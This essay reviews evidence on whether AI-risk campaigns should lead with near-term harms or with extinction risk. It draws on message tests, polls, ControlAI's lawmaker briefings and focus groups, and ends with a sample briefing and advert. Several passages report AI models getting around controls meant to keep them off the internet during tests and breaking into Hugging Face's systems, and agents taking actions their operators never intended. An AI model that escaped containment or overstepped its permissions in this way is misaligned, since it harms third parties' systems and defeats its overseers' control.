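Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children came close enough that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend both. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked worst or second-worst for most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics" is too strong.

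Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message, a one-line story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, sharply lowered the mental health average, which was zero without it. Unlucky wording could have lowered the extinction average in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

The extinction messages may have persuaded people even though they came last. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. Suppose that 3% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, and that 12% would sign after a jobs message, 11% after one about children and 9% after one about extinction. The extinction message would come last of the three, yet it would triple signatures. The order would be the same if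 the rates were 3.3%, 3.2% and 3.1%, but then none of the messages would have much effect. MaxDiff can't distinguish these cases because it has no group that reads nothing.

It also relies on people to judge what would move them, which is a particular problem for the jobs theme. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

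Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public on AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want stronger rules and take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings about it look unpersuasive. But their organisations have an interest in the kind of public campaign the paper recommends.

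### Do people avoid thinking about extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these reasons in the case of AI, but other results allow a rough check.

Their first suggestion is that, as terror management theory predicts, people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message or clinging to their existing beliefs. If that were the main cause, other messages about death should also do badly. But messages about weapons of mass destruction outscored those about inequality and mental health, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers' suicides when discussing the danger to children. People may react differently to their own deaths and to other people's, but a general aversion to death doesn't explain the ranking.

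In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans already thought AI was developing too fast, which suggests that the public can imagine rapid progress. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, might still make such progress seem unrealistic to some people, and could explain why they see no hurry.

The self-reference effect is the tendency to engage with and remember information that relates to oneself. It fits the success of messages about jobs and children better than the other explanations do, and it fits Jain's view of why AI ranks so low. But messages about children came second even among people who weren't parents. People over 65, many of them retired, also responded most strongly to both themes, so a message can apparently feel concrete without being about the listener.

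A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction implausible or less urgent than other problems. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample why they agreed or disagreed with the extinction statement. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned other priorities, 23.4% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. The statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war, which probably prompted many of the comparisons. Self-reported reasons also can't rule out an unconscious defence against thoughts of death. But a speaker can still respond to them by explaining how AI might kill people and why preparations can't wait.

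### What randomised tests add

A master's student at Oxford, who had funding from Lightspeed Grants, ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring persuasion. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles explaining how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was fearful, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

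The fearful article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most. After reading it, 9% chose the highest of seven risk levels, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. Support was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work.

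These results are evidence against the idea that people simply shut out warnings of catastrophe. They don't show that extinction is a better lead than jobs, because nobody read an article about jobs. The student also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. And the student used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the results.

A less formal survey found much smaller effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

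In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The sample is tiny, but a speaker who expects opponents in the room should test a message alongside the opponents' likely reply.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger. This is a reason for caution about MaxDiff, which depends on people's judgments of what is compelling. The argument that experts give substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction was the worst at raising estimates. One reader suggested that this low number pulled people's higher estimates down.

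The main poll had only about 45 people per argument, so the ranking of the arguments could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts also has an interest in the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts' funders include Effective Altruism Funds and others who have backed campaigns on existential risk.

A better test would randomly give people a near-term opening, an extinction opening or nothing, follow both openings with the same request, and count how many people sign or write to a legislator. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12% of people signing, at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group. Ideally they would contact participants again weeks later, since an opening that persuades people to sign may not have a lasting effect on what they care about.

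### Near-term messages can overstate too

Campaigners can be tempted to exaggerate job losses as well as extinction risk. Blue Rose Research, which tests messages that might help Democrats, gives the script of an advert that begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." The advert then promises a guaranteed job, healthcare and housing to people whose work AI takes, paid for by corporations and billionaires.

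*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), says this claim has no credible empirical basis and points out that mainstream economic estimates are nowhere near 75%. ITIF is a think tank that strongly favours productivity-raising technology, so it has an interest in playing down job losses. But the figure still needs support, and Blue Rose's slides cite no source for it.

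ITIF also objects to Blue Rose's forced choices. In one, respondents chose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs in the US". Helping workers won by 58% to 20%. The criticism is fair, because the question makes the second option sound much worse and leaves out the option of doing both. But the criticism doesn't affect AI's rank of 29th among 39 issues, which came from a different exercise.

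Blue Rose based its advice on experiments with more than 1,000 videos, and found that populist messages about AI worked better than messages on other topics. But Blue Rose scored each video by how much it increased support for Democrats. A campaigner who copied the most successful video could make it harder to win Republican votes for an AI safety law.

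## Choosing the opening for an audience and joining the two frames

Message tests average the reactions of hundreds or thousands of people who each spend a few seconds on a sentence, but a campaigner usually has a particular audience in mind. The right opening depends on who that audience is, how long they will listen, what the campaigner wants them to do, and what the campaigner believes.

The choice of opening depends on how much time the audience has, what the speaker is asking for, and what the speaker believes. A legislator with 45 minutes can ask how AI could kill everyone and hear a full answer, but someone scrolling past an advert can't. A request to ban superintelligence makes little sense unless the speaker explains the danger that justifies it, whereas people might support compulsory safety tests for several reasons. A speaker who doubts that AI poses an extinction risk can't honestly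 open with that risk.

### The case for opening with extinction

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners take their cue from the speaker. He says they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

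Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official where the other guests, though urged to speak their minds, went no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry. Soares also reports that of about seven national security professionals approached to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

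This evidence is anecdotal, and it mainly supports stating the belief plainly, not stating it first. A speaker could open with deepfakes and then describe the danger of extinction without embarrassment.

The campaign group ControlAI has better evidence, because it asked lawmakers to do something in public. Its statement for UK parliamentarians begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It ends by asking for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez, who runs the briefings, had met more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had backed the statement. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs who saw it early on had said nobody would sign anything containing the word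 "extinction".

García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advises against opening with an unsupported "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener asks "How so?" and a campaigner with no scientific authority has to prove the claim from scratch. García Martínez instead begins with the experts' 2023 statement, hands over the list of signatories, and then explains what worries them. ControlAI's results come from an extinction opening that relies on the experts' authority, in meetings that typically last 45 minutes.

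### How impressive 125 signatures are

By 5 May 2026 the total had reached 125, with 93 supporters at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, lgonza and a co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they disclose. Their figures allow a rough check:

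| Campaign | Aim | Lawmakers | Months | Lawmakers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 | about 66 | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

The totals aren't quite comparable because the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs, while about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters sat in the House of Lords. ControlAI won over roughly three MPs a month, about the same as Zero Hour and less than half the rate of the People's Pledge.

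However, the other three campaigns started with issues every MP already knew about. The Big Ask also had more than 100 allied organisations and asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and no contacts there when it began. It recruited MPs quickly for a small team with an unfamiliar subject, but not unusually quickly for a campaign in general.

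The success rate also rose. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The message may have improved, but García Martínez says that after 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. The later rate is therefore partly a result of earlier signatures. Both rates show that the word "extinction" doesn't put off everyone who agrees to a meeting, but they don't show that it's the best opening, because ControlAI didn't test a near-term opening on some lawmakers for comparison.

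Signing is a public act with some political risk, so it shows more than polite interest. But it doesn't commit anyone to a view of how likely extinction is, to ranking AI above other issues or to voting for a particular bill. A critic responding to *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay defending ControlAI's approach, searched online for statements about AI by five of the MPs who signed. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the others, the critic found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres' effect on the climate. The check is sensible, though five MPs is a tiny sample.

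Supporters may also have mixed motives. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, spoke to Ahmed (2026) for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* She talked about Britain's reliance on American and Chinese AI before turning to existential risk.

The signatures have helped produce debates and proposals, but no law. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning superintelligence, and the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A minister can accept a warning and still reject the request that comes with it. Narayan had told Parliament that month,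 in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended.

### What a Harvard audience thought before and after

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about Soares's book. The talk lasted 13 minutes and was followed by a longer conversation in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

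Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to skip the second, the measured rise overstates the real change. People may also lean towards the speaker's view when they answer the same question right after a persuasive talk, even anonymously. The result fits ControlAI's experience that people who agree to listen for an hour can handle a blunt message, but it is weak evidence about people who wouldn't have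 come.

### Joining the frames

The American research firm Engagious tried a message that begins with near-term harms and works up to extinction. In July and August 2026 it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends four steps:

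1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, in which AI has already acted against its developers' intentions.
3. Future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humans.
4. Specific rules, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

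The second step was added later. In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't, which fits the wider distrust of company leaders.

For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an incident from July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers no longer seemed to them like implausible fearmongering.

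A real event has an advantage over a prediction because the audience doesn't have to trust the speaker's forecast. In this case they didn't have to trust OpenAI either, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system.

But the groups were small, and no August group heard the July script as a control. Engagious also made other changes that could have helped. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction. Engagious didn't test the four steps in a different order, so its results don't show that present problems have to come first. They better support putting a concrete incident before a prediction of catastrophe. The incident killed no one, so the speaker still has to explain how a more capable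 system could.

### Whether concern about one harm carries over to another

People who worry about jobs may demand retraining, and people who worry about chatbots may demand age limits. Neither policy would stop a company from losing control of a powerful system. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that groups hostile to the industry often disagree about the threat and the remedy. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors caution on AI, describes a wave of state policy aimed at immediate harms such as exploitative chatbots.

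There isn't much direct evidence that concern spreads from near-term harms to extinction. García Martínez says that the spread of sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question existing law and seek a deeper understanding of AI. But in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, ControlAI says that its earlier, more conventional work had unclear results and that progress came with direct briefings about extinction. Both claims are the group's own judgment.

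One reply is that concern doesn't have to carry over if the message asks for a rule that people support either way. Participants in Engagious's July groups supported all six of its proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who wants AI companies to report incidents can therefore ask for that without first convincing everyone that extinction is likely.

Some safeguards also serve both aims. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for a system like aviation's, in which authorities collect and investigate reports of failures. By then, news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents over ten years. Reports could reveal a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as an agent that escapes its test environment. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party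 committee of MPs, listed compulsory incident reporting and independent checks of companies' safety claims among ten gaps in British policy.

The overlap has limits, though, which depend on the details of the proposed rules. OpenAI says an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. A law that only required child-safety tests before a product's release wouldn't have covered that model. The committee lists weak controls on internal use and training as a separate gap. A campaigner worried about extinction should therefore check that the rules cover what companies do before release. A campaigner who thinks only a ban on superintelligence would be enough can't rely on shared safeguards, and will eventually have to make the case about extinction.

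Soares raises a related problem with modest requests. SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, and listeners notice the mismatch. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. Still, a speaker who warns of possible extinction and then asks for incident reports should explain why reports are a useful first step and what else might be necessary.

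### Whether the opening misleads

If a campaigner who cares mostly about extinction opens with harms to children because that message tests better, listeners might reasonably feel tricked when they find out. García Martínez objects to concealment on principle, telling advocates that lawmakers "deserve to hear the truth from you". She also makes the practical argument that people lose trust in a speaker whose message changes between audiences.

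That is a good argument against hiding a belief, but it doesn't settle which concern should come first. People often begin with what a listener already knows, and most people who fear extinction also care about harm to children. The opening is misleading if it gives listeners a false idea of why the speaker came or what the law would do. A speaker can avoid this by naming the main worry before asking for anything, and by requesting a law that would help with the harm in the opening. Speakers can also ask themselves whether they would mind this audience hearing the version written for another one. The same standard applies to a sceptic who thinks extinction talk is hype but is tempted to use it to get attention.

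### One request, two openings

A hypothetical British campaigner mainly fears extinction from AI but also worries about its harm to children. The campaigner wants a law requiring developers of the most powerful AI to let independent experts test it for harm to children and for loss of control. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, including any during internal testing. The campaigner has ten minutes with an MP and enough money for a 30-second advert.

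The briefing could begin:

> "In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That risk is the main reason I'm here. I'd like to explain why they're worried, and then ask you to publicly support one law."

This opening leads with extinction because an MP can ask questions and ControlAI has shown that many MPs will listen. It names scientists but not company leaders, so the MP has less reason to suspect a sales pitch. It also mentions the request early. An MP once interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

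The campaigner could then spend three minutes on why developers might lose control of AI systems. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. Narayan's statement about the summer's incidents would come next, since an MP may trust a minister's account more than a campaigner's. A minute on how the same law would protect children would leave about four minutes for questions and the request. ControlAI usually gets much more than ten minutes, so its success rate probably overstates the chance of success in a meeting this short.

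Another MP might need a different order. *Guardrails for growth* opens with AI's economic benefits and argues that Britain will miss them if people don't trust the technology. With a member of the committee behind it, the campaigner could start with those benefits and still mention extinction before making the request.

The advert could run:

> "Your child's toys must be safe by law, but no British law makes companies let independent experts test the most powerful AI before your child talks to it. In July, AI models being tested broke into another company's computers. Some of the scientists who pioneered AI fear it could one day kill everyone. Tell your MP to make AI companies allow independent tests and report serious incidents."

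The advert leads with children because viewers cannot ask "How so?" Messages about jobs did slightly better in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, but this law wouldn't save anyone's job. The advert still mentions extinction, so people who write to their MP know what else the campaign is about.

It is easy to overstate a claim in a short message. ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". In their one-sentence statement from 2023, the experts asked for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, but they didn't say that the two risks were equal.

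The briefing is failing if the MP is friendly but does nothing. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so a better test is whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to host an event. It is also a bad sign if the MP can't explain the reason for the law in their own words. If most of the ten minutes is spent on whether extinction is possible, the campaigner should try starting with the incident.

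The advert is failing if many people watch it but few write to their MP. It's also failing if they write only to demand age limits for chatbots, because their concern about children hasn't led them to support the rest of the law. If replies mostly mock the line about killing everyone, the campaigner could explain the danger better or name the scientists, but deleting the line would make the advert less than candid again.

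The campaigner can run a randomised test of the advert, but briefings are much harder to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in three MPs signing to one in two, the campaigner would need nearly 140 meetings with each opening. ControlAI's 125 signatures came from just over 160 meetings in total.
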